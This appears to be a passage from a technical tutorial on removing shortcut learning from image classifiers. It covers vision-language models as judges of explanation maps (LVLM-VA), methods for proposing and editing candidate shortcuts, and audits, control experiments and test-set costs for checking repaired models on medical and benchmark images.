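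Useful evidence can also lie outside the object. Elisha and colleagues point out that a branch can help identify a lorikeet, and water can help identify a duck. A mask of the bird alone would discard both, while a list of concepts can include them. But on Waterbirds, water is the shortcut that the classifier has to unlearn, and a language model that sees only the word "waterbird" might well propose it. CFT would then reward the classifier for focusing on the water. Checking how often a concept appears wouldn't catch this, because water appears in nearly all the waterbird photographs. Someone who knows where the classifier will be used has to read the list and remove such entries. This would take a few minutes for two classes with four concepts each, but hours for CFT's 1,852 concepts.

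It is hardest to predict how well a segmentation model will work on images unlike those it learned from. Elisha and colleagues warn that GPT-4o-mini's lists may be imprecise or incomplete for medical and satellite images, and they recommend lists written by experts. They also found that Grounded-SAM misses more of the parts that cover less than 2% of the image, which is about the size of one cell in the Grad-CAM grid. A bandage is usually much larger, but many pen marks and the small scars on the chest X-rays described earlier would fall below that size, so a person would still have to draw their masks.

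## Vision-language models as judges of a model's reasons

A segmentation model can outline a bandage, but it can't decide whether the classifier was right to use it. A vision-language model can attempt that decision, because it can compare an explanation map with a written description of the class. Koebler and colleagues built a method around this idea for their skin lesions and knee X-rays and called it LVLM-Aided Visual Alignment, or LVLM-VA. (LVLM stands for large vision-language model.)

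### From a class description to a mask

LVLM-VA has five steps.

1. Describe: an expert writes one sentence about what each class looks like.
2. Split: software computes an explanation map for each selected training image and divides it into clusters.
3. Criticise: a vision-language model, the critic, describes what each cluster covers and whether that area is relevant to the class.
4. Judge: a language model turns the critic's text into a yes-or-no verdict on each cluster.
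5. Retrain: the rejected clusters form a region mask for the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The selected images are the ones on which the classifier is most confident, since these are the most likely to contain the shortcut.

One knee X-ray has a hospital tag in the bottom left corner, a letter that shows which leg it is. The classifier has learned to treat such tags as evidence of a healthy knee. The expert has described healthy knees as having normal joint spacing and smooth surfaces, and arthritic ones as having narrowed spaces and bone spurs. The critic receives the X-ray, a map of the coloured clusters, an overlay of the two, and the correct class with its description. It might write that the grey cluster covers part of the joint and the pink one covers the letter. The judge receives this text but no images, and rejects only the pink cluster. The mask is then 1 on the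 pink cluster and 0 elsewhere, so retraining penalises the classifier for responding to the corner with the tag.

The clusters follow the classifier's evidence rather than the outlines of objects. The explanation method, DeepLIFT-SHAP, compares the X-ray with 25 reference images and divides the difference in the classifier's output among the pixels. LVLM-VA drops the negative values and scales the rest to add up to 1:

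$$p_i = \frac{\Phi_i^+}{\sum_k \Phi_k^+}$$

Here Φ⁺ is the positive part of the explanation map and *i* indexes pixels. Suppose the tag has an attribution of 6, three parts of the knee have 2, 1 and 1, and a fourth has −3. The scaled values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. A Gaussian mixture then represents the locations of these values as overlapping ellipses, and each pixel goes to the ellipse that fits it best. An ellipse's weight is its share of the positive attribution, so one that captured only the tag would have a weight of 0.6.

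Every pixel belongs to a cluster, even if it has no attribution, so a rejected cluster can cover much more than the tag. This does little harm when the tag is in an empty corner of an X-ray, but if the tag were close to the joint, rejecting the cluster could penalise useful evidence.

With too few clusters, the shortcut and the proper evidence fall into the same cluster. On the knee X-rays, verdict accuracy was 0.68 with three clusters, 0.84 with five and 0.86 with seven or nine. Koebler and colleagues used seven for both medical datasets.

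### The critic already knows the shortcut

The expert's descriptions cover only the classes, but the developer's prompts to the critic also name the shortcut. The knee prompt identifies the letters R and L as spurious. The skin prompt does the same for adhesive bandages and describes them as colourful and usually larger than the lesion. The Decoy MNIST prompt mentions the squares in the corners. The experiments therefore test whether the models can recognise and reject a known shortcut, but not whether they would find one that nobody had noticed.

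The two medical prompts also set different rules. On the knee X-rays, the judge rejects clusters that contain a tag, unless they also contain a large area of the knee. It accepts all other clusters because the critic can't identify which part of a knee matters. On the skin photographs, the judge accepts only clusters on the lesion. This rule also excludes shortcuts nobody has noticed, but it would penalise good evidence if a cluster were wrongly placed outside the lesion.

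### Results with GPT-4o

Koebler and colleagues used GPT-4o as both critic and judge in their main tests. On Decoy MNIST, they corrected a small network with 256 images and three clusters per image. At a guidance weight of 10⁵, accuracy and the share of attribution outside the decoy square were both close to those from true masks. But accuracy drops sharply around that weight.

The medical tests used 256 knee X-rays or 1,024 skin photographs to correct a ResNet-50, and repeated the training with seven random seeds. The table compares LVLM-VA with three methods that don't use explanations. Subsampling discards images until the groups are equal in size. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that an early version of the model misclassified. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set.

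| Method | Knee, worst group | Knee, group average | Skin, worst group | Skin, group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.0% | 58.8% | 23.0% | 74.0% |
| LVLM-VA | 19.1% | 59.5% | 44.6% | 74.9% |
| Subsampling | 34.6% | 48.7% | 50.9% | 63.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 4.7% | 56.9% | 31.0% | 72.4% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 2.6% | 57.1% | 17.7% | 68.7% |

LVLM-VA was the only method that clearly raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets without lowering the average. But the corrected classifiers are still poor. On the knee test set, the classifier gets about 81 of the 100 X-rays in its worst group wrong. Subsampling has higher worst-group accuracy on that test set, but its average accuracy of 48.7% is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

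The medical tests don't include a classifier corrected with hand-drawn masks. The only evidence that automatic verdicts work nearly as well as true masks comes from Decoy MNIST, whose squares are much easier to recognise than anything in a medical image. The remaining errors on the knee images could come from wrong verdicts, from the guidance loss or from a network that never learned to recognise arthritis well.

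LVLM-VA also made the skin classifier somewhat less sensitive to changes that affect the whole photograph. The corrected classifier lost 5.5 points less accuracy than the original when the contrast was altered at test time, and 2.2 points less when the photographs were blurred. This modest benefit doesn't show that the method can correct a shortcut that has no specific location in the image, such as a colour tint.

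In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging answered 26 questions. They agreed with the models' choice of irrelevant clusters in 88% of cases and with the critic's reasoning in 87%. They found the corrected classifier's explanation maps closer to their expectations in 86% of cases. These participants can recognise a tag or a bandage, but their agreement is weaker evidence on medical questions, such as which part of a joint matters.

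### Comparing judge models

Koebler and colleagues repeated the knee test with other models. The table gives November 2025 prices per million input tokens (the pieces of text and image that providers bill for). The gain is the rise in worst-group accuracy (0.16 means 16 percentage points), shown with its standard deviation over seven seeds.

| Critic and judge | Regions | Price | Verdict accuracy | Worst-group gain |
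|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | clusters | $2.50 | 0.87 | 0.16 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | clusters | $1.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 ± 0.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | clusters | $0.15 | 0.42 | 0.09 ± 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Segment Anything | $2.50 | 0.87 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |

Among open-weight models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, Llama-4-Scout reached a verdict accuracy of 0.88, about the same as GPT-4o, while a pair of Qwen3 models reached only 0.46. Koebler and colleagues report no worst-group gains for Llama-4-Scout or the Qwen3 pair.

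The paper defines verdict accuracy in two ways, so it is unclear exactly what these accuracies measure. In the main text, it is the share of rejected clusters that contain part of the shortcut, which ignores missed shortcuts. In the appendix, it is the share of clusters containing the shortcut that the judge rejected, which ignores false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 clusters contain part of the shortcut. A judge that rejects ten of those 20 and nothing else scores 1.00 by the main text's definition and 0.50 by the appendix's. A judge that rejects all 100 clusters scores 0.20 and 1.00. GPT-5's perfect score therefore rules out either false alarms or missed shortcuts, depending on which definition was used. A developer comparing judges should measure both kinds of error.

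If the appendix is right, it helps explain the weaker model's gain. About 143 of the 256 selected X-rays have a tag. If each tag falls into one cluster, GPT-4o-mini rejected about 60 of the tags, GPT-4o about 125 and GPT-5 all 143. Sixty mostly correct masks could well produce a useful gain, since corrections on some images can carry over to others. The gains of GPT-4o and GPT-5 are too close to tell apart with seven seeds.

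With Segment Anything, the gain fell from 0.16 to 0.11 although verdict accuracy stayed the same, so accurate verdicts are not enough to preserve the gain. Segment Anything often put the tag and part of the knee into one region. Rejecting that region would penalise evidence from the knee, and accepting it would leave the model's reliance on the tag uncorrected.

### What the queries cost

Assuming the critic's prompt and three images take 2,000 input tokens per X-ray, the 256 knee X-rays use 512,000 tokens. This costs $1.28 with GPT-4o at $2.50 per million tokens, or $0.64 with GPT-5 at its November 2025 price. These figures leave out the critic's output and the judge's calls. Even if those made the total five times as large, GPT-4o would cost only $6.40.

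Human annotators would cost little more than GPT-4o for a tag that anyone can recognise. Looking through 256 X-rays at one second each and drawing four-click boxes around 143 tags at 7 seconds each would take 21 minutes, or about $4.16 at the crowd rate of $11.90 an hour. The boxes would probably contain fewer mistakes than GPT-4o's verdicts, so saving a few dollars is a poor reason to use a model for this task.

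The calculation changes when a specialist has to mark the images. Boxing the lesion in 1,024 skin photographs would take a dermatologist two hours, or about $300 at $150 an hour, while the critic's input would cost $5.12. But with LVLM-VA the dermatologist still has to describe the classes. Koebler and colleagues used one sentence of 25 to 30 words for each class, which might take an hour to write and try out. If the descriptions took six hours, as estimated earlier for a comparable text task, they would cost $900, three times as much as the boxes. LVLM-VA therefore saves specialist time only if a short description works early on, or if the same description serves many more images.

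### Judging candidate shortcuts

A vision-language model can also suggest what the shortcut might be. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) tested a method for this called MD-PEEL. A vision-language model captions images the classifier got wrong or was unsure about, and images it got right with high confidence. A language model turns consistent differences between the two sets of captions into hypotheses, such as "the classifier uses the background". An image editor then adds or removes the suspected feature. MD-PEEL keeps a hypothesis only if these edits change the classifier's output more than comparable edits that shouldn't matter.

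That last test makes the method less dependent on the vision-language model's judgment, because it uses the classifier's response to determine whether a feature matters. But the result depends on the comparison edit. When Alavi compared background changes with small pixel changes, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 harmless edits. It confirmed none after Alavi switched the comparison to harmless edits of the same kind, such as replacing one land background with another. Alavi made that switch after seeing the problem, so the new comparison needs a fresh test.

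MD-PEEL identified the background as the shortcut on Waterbirds and both planted shortcuts on UrbanCars. Correcting the classifiers was harder. With exact edits by a program, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.1% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 94.1% on UrbanCars. With edits from a generative model, it reached only 80.0% and 72.0%. On the CelebA portraits, it fell slightly, from 44.8% to 42.8%. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those the validator accepted changed the background to the other kind.

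*BiasEdit* (2026) finds candidate shortcuts from image attributes that vision-language models name, then creates counterexamples with text-guided editing. It reports improvements without manual annotation, even when every training image follows the shortcut.

### Judging edited images

When training uses edited images, a model has to check that each edit leaves the true class unchanged. If an edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but the label stays "waterbird", the classifier receives a false label. Alavi worked out how many such errors training can tolerate in a simple linear model. If one shortcut remains uncorrected, the limit is

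$$\delta^* = \frac{p-\rho}{2p-1}$$

where *p* is how often the proper evidence agrees with the label and *ρ* is how often the remaining shortcut does. If the bird always matches the label and a watermark matches it 90% of the time, the limit is 10%. Beyond that, the watermark is a more reliable guide to the labels in the edited images than the bird is.

Alavi tested this with photographs of birds that had two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Random backgrounds corrected the background shortcut while the watermark stayed in place. With no wrong edits, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. When 5% of the edits swapped the bird but kept the label, accuracy fell to 63.4%. The formula had given a limit of 10%, but it assumes the classes are equally common, and only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Accounting for this imbalance lowers the limit to 3%, which fits the results better, though Alavi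 derived this version only after the original prediction failed.

These limits don't apply directly to LVLM-VA, because a wrong cluster verdict penalises useful evidence but doesn't mislabel the image. But they show how strict a judge of edited images must be. In another of Alavi's tests, a network learned to make edits with CLIP as the validator. The network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

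Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which also trains on edited images, can use several kinds of judge, or "teacher". *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) compares a human, a network trained on unbiased data, and an automatic rule that needs a mask of the proper evidence. The rule adds up the changes inside the mask and subtracts the changes outside it. If an edit changes the lesion by 2 and the bandage by 5, the result is −3, which means the edit mostly affected the bandage, so the image can keep its original label. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) groups the edits beforehand so that the feedback can scale to many more images.

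The 2025 experiments also include a teacher that accepts or rejects edits at random, which shows how much of the improvement comes just from training on more varied images. Rejecting random clusters would give LVLM-VA the same kind of control as the arbitrary masks described earlier.

### When the judge shares the mistake

Delzer and Bender point out that counterfactual knowledge distillation assumes an unbiased teacher. A vision-language model may be biased, because it can learn shortcuts of its own. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns in everyday photographs and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models hadn't seen, but lowered their overall performance.

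Medical images contain many similar cues. *MedQA-MM* (2026) lists arrows that point at the abnormality, tubes and drains that reveal a patient's treatment, and markers that show how the X-ray was taken. Those markers can correlate with how ill the patient is, much as the hospital tags correlate with healthy knees. The LVLM-VA prompts include a warning that the tags are spurious, but the critic gets no warning about a shortcut nobody has identified and may describe it as good evidence.

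The critic could also write a plausible answer without examining the image properly. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, gave a medical model only the text of questions about chest X-rays. It answered 55.3% correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that also received the X-rays. *To See or To Please* (2026) replaced images with blank ones, and in 28.1% of 9,000 tests the models detected that the image was blank but still made up an answer. In LVLM-VA, the critic receives the correct class and its description, so if the text mentions bone spurs, the critic might report them in a cluster that shows none.

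The judge can't correct such an error, because it receives only the critic's text. Giving it the image as well might not help much. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were right. They varied only the explanation given with each image and answer. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with an ordinary justification, and 28.6% with a step-by-step rationale.

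The models also rejected fewer correct answers, so the explanations seem to have made them more willing to accept any answer rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so that figure alone would hide most of the problem. Two of the 14 models, however, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Vague text that didn't refer to the image had almost no effect, so the specific details of a false explanation seem to make it persuasive.

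A safer arrangement is to have a second vision-language model judge each cluster from the image alone, without the critic's text, and to send disagreements to a person. This avoids the influence of the critic's explanation, but both models may still share the same shortcut. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) offers a way to test for that before choosing a judge. It edits images so that a cue suggests the wrong answer, then subtracts the error rate under a similar edit that doesn't mislead:

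$$R = \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - \Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control edit})$$

For the skin lesions, a developer could paste bandages onto photographs of malignant lesions and ask the candidate judge to classify them, using plain grey patches of the same size as the control. If the judge is wrong on 40% of the photographs with bandages and 25% of those with grey patches, *R* is 0.15. This judge treats bandages as a sign of a benign lesion, so it would be a poor choice for deciding whether the classifier may use them.

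A judge can agree with people on the quality of an explanation and still make these errors. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found rank correlations with human scores of 0.92 for conciseness and 0.90 for comprehensibility. A judge can assess both from the wording, so a false explanation could score well if it is concise and clear. *CBX-Bench* (2026) uses a more relevant comparison. It gives five models the image, the classifier's prediction and the concepts behind it, then compares the explanations they prefer with those people prefer.

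### Language guidance without a judge

Class descriptions can also influence training directly, without clusters or verdicts. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this with a language model that stays fixed during training.

Explicit guidance turns each class description into a list of numbers and compares every pair of images in a training batch. The loss is

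$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\left\|S_v-S_l\right\|^2$$

where *N* is the number of images, *S*<sub>v</sub> holds the similarity between the classifier's features for each pair and *S*<sub>l</sub> holds the similarity between their class descriptions. Two waterbirds share a description, so their language similarity is 1. If one is on water and the other on land and their visual features have a similarity of 0.4, the squared difference is 0.36, and training makes the features more alike.

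Implicit guidance passes the image network's features through a block from a language model before they reach the final classifier, without adding a loss. This block remains part of the finished model, whereas explicit guidance needs the language model only during training.

The table gives accuracy on three datasets with shortcuts. In Tinted-CIFAR10, each of the ten classes has its own colour tint. In Skewed-CelebA, the training portraits mostly show blonde women and non-blonde men.

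| Test images | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Waterbirds, all groups | 62.6% | 64.3% | 65.2% |
| Skewed-CelebA, women who aren't blonde | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
| Skewed-CelebA, blonde men | 56.4% | 68.3% | 69.8% |
| Tinted-CIFAR10 | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

The gains on the portraits are large, but four out of five waterbirds on land are still misclassified. On Tinted-CIFAR10, accuracy is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The explicit loss has a weakness when a shortcut is very strong. If every waterbird in the training set is on water, the network can make all waterbirds look alike by using the water, and the loss doesn't penalise this.

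Gowda and colleagues' methods use descriptions to identify which classes resemble each other, but do not check what the classifier relied on. They are an inexpensive addition to ordinary training but do not replace feedback on reasons. Explicit guidance may still be worth trying because it also raised accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary photograph dataset, from 58.7% to 65.6%. Implicit guidance did better on the shortcut datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, another ordinary dataset, from 77.0% to 74.1%.

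### The decisions left to people

With LVLM-VA, nobody has to draw masks, but someone still has to write the class descriptions, label the images and supply example verdicts for the judge. In the published experiments, the developer also had to know the shortcut well enough to describe it in the prompt. The examples need as much care as the descriptions, because they guide the judge's verdict on every image. For instance, how they treat clusters that contain both a tag and part of the knee affects whether the classifier loses some good evidence or keeps some of the shortcut.

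Descriptions can be misleading or hard to write. In the skin descriptions given to the critic, benign lesions cover a small part of the image and malignant ones a large part. Lesion size can matter to a diagnosis, but size in a photograph also depends on how close the camera was. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may struggle to describe a pattern they have learned to recognise by experience.

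Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. A chest drain is legitimate evidence if the classifier has to identify medical devices, but a shortcut if it has to detect an untreated collapsed lung. The image is the same in both cases, so even a perfect vision-language model couldn't determine which applies without knowing the classifier's purpose. A person has to decide whether the drain counts as legitimate evidence before the vision-language model judges the first cluster, because a wrong decision would affect every image that contains a drain.

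## Checking the feedback and the repaired model

Machine-generated masks and verdicts can be wrong, and a classifier can look repaired while it still relies on the shortcut. Four checks guard against these problems: auditing a sample of the feedback, retraining with meaningless masks, adding and removing the shortcut in test images, and measuring worst-group accuracy on enough real photographs. They are listed roughly from least to most work, so a failure in an early check can save the work of running the later ones.

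### Auditing a sample of the feedback

Suppose a segmentation model has outlined the lesion in all 3,600 skin photographs. A person checks 50 of the masks, picked at random, and finds 45 correct. The best estimate of the model's accuracy is 90%, but a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

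Here *p̂* is the share of correct masks in the sample, *n* is the sample size, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 correct masks out of 50, the interval runs from 79% to 96%, so the full set could contain about 160 to 770 bad masks. Checking 200 masks and finding 180 correct would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%. At 4 seconds a mask, that would take 13 minutes instead of 3.

False alarms and missed shortcuts need separate samples. Suppose the prompt is "bandage", and the model outlines something in 850 photographs and nothing in the other 2,750. Checking 50 outlines shows how often the model marks something that isn't a bandage, but finding missed bandages requires checking photographs without an outline. If a sample of 50 of these contains no bandage, the true share could still be as high as about 3/50, or 6%, which would mean 165 missed bandages. If a sample of 300 contains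 none, the limit falls to 1%, or about 28 bandages. Checking 300 photographs takes five minutes at one second each.

A single accuracy figure would hide this problem, because a model that never outlined anything would still be correct on three quarters of the photographs. A vision-language model's verdicts also need to be checked separately, on one sample of rejected clusters and one of accepted clusters.

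The errors may also be concentrated in one class. If the 50 lesion masks are split evenly between benign and malignant lesions and all five errors are on malignant ones, mask accuracy for that class is 80%, with an interval from 61% to 91%. Five unrelated errors would all fall in the same class about 5% of the time, so this pattern justifies checking more malignant masks before training. If the incorrect masks leave out the irregular border, for example, the guidance loss would penalise the classifier for using one of the main signs of cancer.

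Random sampling doesn't work for a very small group. Only 10 of the 910 bandaged lesions are malignant, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them about half the time at best. Checking all ten takes less than a minute.

### Retraining with meaningless masks

An audit shows whether the masks are accurate, but not whether their accuracy improved the classifier. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this in visual question answering (VQA), where a model answers a question about a photograph. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about sport have the answer "tennis", a model might give that answer whatever the photograph shows. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this guessing because the common answers in its test set differ from those in its training set.

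HINT (the reward method from the decoy tests) and a related method called SCR use marks on the relevant image regions to make the model depend more on the photograph. Shrestha and colleagues retrained the same model with the marks inverted, so that irrelevant regions counted as relevant, and then with random marks. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Regions marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
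|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant ones | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

When a control matches the real feedback like this, the gain came from regularisation and not from the annotation. The extra loss made the model fit its training data less closely. That helped here because the training data included the misleading link between questions and answers. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the marks with a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero. With this loss applied to just 1% of the training set, the model reached 48.9%.

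The control also shows how much of a gain comes from the feedback itself. LVLM-VA raised worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions by about 22 points. If rejecting random clusters had raised it by 17, the vision-language model's verdicts would account for only about 5 of the 22.

Later work showed that annotation can make a real difference. In *VisFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal combined four kinds of guidance:

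- Sufficiency trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone.
- Uncertainty trains it to spread its probability evenly over the answers when it receives only irrelevant regions.
- Invariance penalises importance scores on irrelevant regions.
- Alignment rewards explanations that resemble the human marks.

They tested the method on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, after changing how often each answer occurred. They also replaced the correct regions with random ones, first for all four terms and then for one term at a time.

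| Training | Accuracy with changed answer frequencies |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 36.8% |
| Best method without annotation | 39.1% |
| All four terms, correct regions | 43.8% |
| All four terms, random regions | 33.3% |
| Random regions for sufficiency only | 36.7% |
| Random regions for alignment only | 39.6% |
| Random regions for uncertainty only | 41.9% |
| Random regions for invariance only | 44.2% |

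Random regions did worse than no guidance, so the gain from correct regions wasn't just regularisation. But the invariance term, which is the closest of the four to the loss of Ross and colleagues, worked as well with random regions as with correct ones. A developer who combines several losses should therefore run the random-region control for each of them, because one loss may account for the whole gain.

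The 10.5-point gap between correct and random regions also overstates the value of the annotation, because random regions harm the model by training it to answer from parts of the scene that may not contain the answer. The correct regions added 4.7 points over the best method that needs no annotation.

A control trained with random masks can also match the real masks because the real ones are nearly as inaccurate. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests of these methods used largely inaccurate data about what each region contained, and that the methods can be much more effective once this is corrected. This is one reason to audit the masks first. If they pass the audit and the control still matches, the developer can stop buying masks for that loss.

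Masks moved to empty areas, like the arbitrary rectangles in the decoy tests, are a safer control than real masks shuffled among the images. Shuffling preserves the masks' sizes and shapes, but the grey square in Decoy MNIST has only four possible positions, so a quarter of the shuffled masks would still cover it. That leaves 15,000 correct masks, when a few dozen are enough to correct the network. The control would then succeed for the same reason as the real masks, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the real masks were useless. The control should get the same search for a guidance weight and the same number of training runs as the real masks.

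### Why the map can change without the predictions

Input gradients reflect only very small changes to an image, so a guidance loss can bring them to zero on every training photograph while a large change, such as adding a whole bandage, still alters the prediction. Suppose *b* is the opacity of a bandage, from 0 for no bandage to 1 for an ordinary one, and the malignancy score includes the term

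$$g(b) = -3\,(3b^2 - 2b^3), \qquad g'(b) = -18\,b\,(1-b)$$

| Opacity *b* | Effect on score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |

Real photographs either have a bandage or don't, so the gradient is zero in all of them. The explanation map shows nothing on the bandage, and the penalty can't fall any further. Yet adding a bandage lowers the malignancy score by 3, which could easily change the prediction from "malignant" to "benign".

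Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, proved a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of models that fit smooth curves to data. Even if the gradient for the shortcut is zero at every training point, the output can change when the shortcut changes, unless the fitted function is very smooth. They saw the same effect in a small neural network trained on points with two coordinates, where only the first was supposed to matter. With a gradient penalty and little smoothing, the boundary between the classes ignored the second coordinate near each training point but curved between those points. Strong smoothing straightened the boundary, but it can stop a model from learning fine distinctions.

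Their remedy, like CAIPI's altered copies, changes the marked region during training and keeps the label. The most practical version searches for the change that most increases the classification loss. They tested it on skin photographs in which about half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them. The table gives accuracy for each group.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
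|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| Both | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The gradient penalty gained 11 points on benign lesions without a patch but lost 16 on malignant ones. A classifier that labeled more lesions benign, with or without a patch, would show the same pattern. A developer can test for this by raising the original classifier's threshold for "malignant" until it also detects only 63.2% of the cancers. If it then classifies about 67% of the unpatched benign lesions correctly, changing the threshold works as well as the penalty. Combining the two methods gave a better balance, although it still missed 9 more cancers in every 100 than the original classifier. The results group all malignant lesions together, so they don't show what happens to a cancer with a patch beside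 it.

A penalty can also fall because the model becomes less sensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues found this on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, in which the digit fills one half of the image and a misleading pattern fills the other. After training with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the misleading half was only 0.0023, but still about a quarter as large as the gradient on the digit. Detecting this requires comparing the gradients on the two halves rather than looking only at the size of the penalty.

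Checking the map with a second explanation method takes little effort, but the result is hard to interpret. On ISIC19, the loss of Ross and colleagues improved input-gradient maps far more than LIME maps. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) reports the same pattern on Decoy MNIST, where LIME maps still highlighted 32.1% of the square although test accuracy had fully recovered. Penalising input gradients and Grad-CAM together lowered the figure for Grad-CAM from 13.3% to 3.1%, but the figure for LIME was still 29.6%. A clean map from one method or a bad map from another is therefore only weak evidence about whether the model has been repaired.

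In Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, real marks made HINT's and SCR's explanations match the relevant regions better than random marks did, but accuracy was the same. Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing tests also showed that explanation maps and predictions don't always change together.

### Adding and removing the shortcut

A more direct test is to change the shortcut and count how many predictions change. For the skin lesions, the developer could adapt the pasted-bandage test for vision-language judges and add a step that removes the bandage.

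1. Take malignant test photographs without a bandage that the classifier gets right.
2. Paste a bandage beside each lesion and count how many predictions change to benign.
3. Repeat with a plain, skin-coloured patch of the same size as the control, and subtract this count from the first.
4. Take benign photographs with a bandage, replace the bandage with skin, and count how many predictions change to malignant.

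Suppose the bandage changes the predictions for 60 of 200 malignant photographs and the plain patch changes 14. The difference of 46, or 23% of the photographs, is the effect of the bandage itself. If the counts after retraining are 16 and 12, the remaining difference of four could easily be due to chance.

Heo and colleagues found low accuracy on benign lesions without bandages, which suggests that a classifier may treat a missing bandage as a sign of cancer. Adding a bandage can miss this problem, but removing one tests for it, because such a classifier would then call many benign lesions malignant.

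This test needs no photographs from the rare group, because pasting turns common ones into rare ones. Heo and colleagues used a similar test for a plant classifier that had relied on the background. They had no test images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced every background with one uniform colour, the average of all training pixels. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% with labels alone, 68.2% with the gradient penalty and 78.5% with worst-case changes.

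The comparison favours methods that alter the background during training, because the test alters it in much the same way. A developer who trains on altered copies should test with bandages and replacement skin that the classifier hasn't seen. A test with pasted bandages may also miss other differences between real photographs. Heo and colleagues suggest that benign lesions with a patch are easier to classify even when the model ignores the patch, because the photographs show them at a smaller scale.

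A classifier can pass this test and still be inaccurate. Ying and colleagues calculated a related score, how often predictions stay the same when irrelevant regions are added to an image. They also measured accuracy on a test set that changed how questions related to answers. Across 100 models, the score's correlation with that accuracy was 0.16, compared with 0.86 for ordinary test accuracy. The weak correlation is unsurprising, because the test set kept the irrelevant regions the same. But a classifier that ignores bandages may still be bad at recognising melanoma, and finding that out requires correctly labelled photographs.

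### The cost of a reliable test set

The uncertainty in a group's accuracy depends on how many test images the group contains:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2}$$

SE is the standard error, *p* is the true accuracy, and *n* is the number of images. With 10 malignant lesions beside a bandage and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is √(0.21/10), or about 14 points. A classifier that gets seven of the ten right could have a true accuracy between about 40% and 89%. A standard error of 5 points requires 0.21/0.0025 = 84 images, and 3 points requires 233. The accuracy isn't known beforehand, so the safest plan is to assume 50%. For a 5-point standard error, that gives the 100 images per group recommended earlier, or 200 with a separate set for the final test.

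Most of the expense comes from finding these images. In the skin-lesion set, one photograph in 360 shows a malignant lesion with a bandage. At that rate, 84 of them would require about 30,000 photographs. The bill depends mainly on whether the diagnoses already exist:

| Starting point | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses on file | crowd workers check 15,120 malignant lesions for bandages | $50 |
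| No diagnoses, bandages sorted first | crowd workers check 30,240 photographs, a dermatologist labels the 7,644 with a bandage | about $19,200 |
| No diagnoses, no sorting | a dermatologist labels all 30,240 | $75,600 |

These figures assume one second per bandage check at $11.90 an hour and one minute per diagnosis at $150 an hour. They leave out the cost of obtaining the photographs, which could exceed all the other costs combined for a rare disease. A clinic may be able to avoid most of the search by photographing each of the next 84 malignant lesions twice, once with a bandage beside it and once without. This would also give the developer real pairs of photographs for the test that adds and removes bandages.

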